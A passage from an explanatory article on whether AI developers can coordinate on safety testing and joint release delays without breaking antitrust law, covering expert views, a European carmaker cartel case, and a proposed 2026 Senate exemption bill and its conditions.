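Some lawyers think AI developers could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run, and that the law protects restrictions that are a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow. For example, developers might agree on a test for dangerous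 biological knowledge that takes three weeks to run, while each decides for itself when to release its model. That would be easier to defend than an agreement to wait three weeks, though a court might still ask whether the test needed to take so long.

Clubic also cites a European case that may discourage AI developers. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars that had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. This is almost the reverse of what AI developers have in mind, since the carmakers set a joint maximum standard rather than a minimum. But the case shows that a legitimate technical project can turn into an illegal agreement, and that an exemption in US law would not protect companies in Europe.

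#### The proposed exemption

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill that the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would protect both kinds of cooperation. The risks it lists include weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, theft or distillation by hostile states, and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. Companies could share information about these risks and help each other address them. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

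To claim this protection in court, companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose they had was insubstantial. The bill's information-sharing provisions do not permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. The government could still ask a court to stop a joint delay that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for instance by helping a less careful developer take the lead.

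These conditions address part of Ferguson's suspicion, because a cartel would find it hard to prove that it had no commercial motive. An honest developer might also struggle to prove this, since a delay that reduces danger can also give it time to catch up. The bill does less about secrecy, because it would keep the companies' notices to the Justice Department from the public, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn that a joint delay existed. Douek's complaint about platforms that cooperate without adequate oversight would apply more strongly here, because the agreement would affect what everyone could buy.

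The bill's prospects are unclear. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes lawmakers still arguing in early December over what to add to that bill, but mainly discusses export controls on chips.

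Congress could avoid much of the antitrust difficulty by requiring a delay itself. Any developer may already slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law, and if a law made every developer wait, they would not need to agree with one another to do so. A legal requirement to wait the 60 to 90 days Amodei has asked for would also cover developers that would never have joined a voluntary scheme. Smaller companies could still object that a long delay favors the leaders, so lawmakers would have to decide which models are dangerous enough to justify one.
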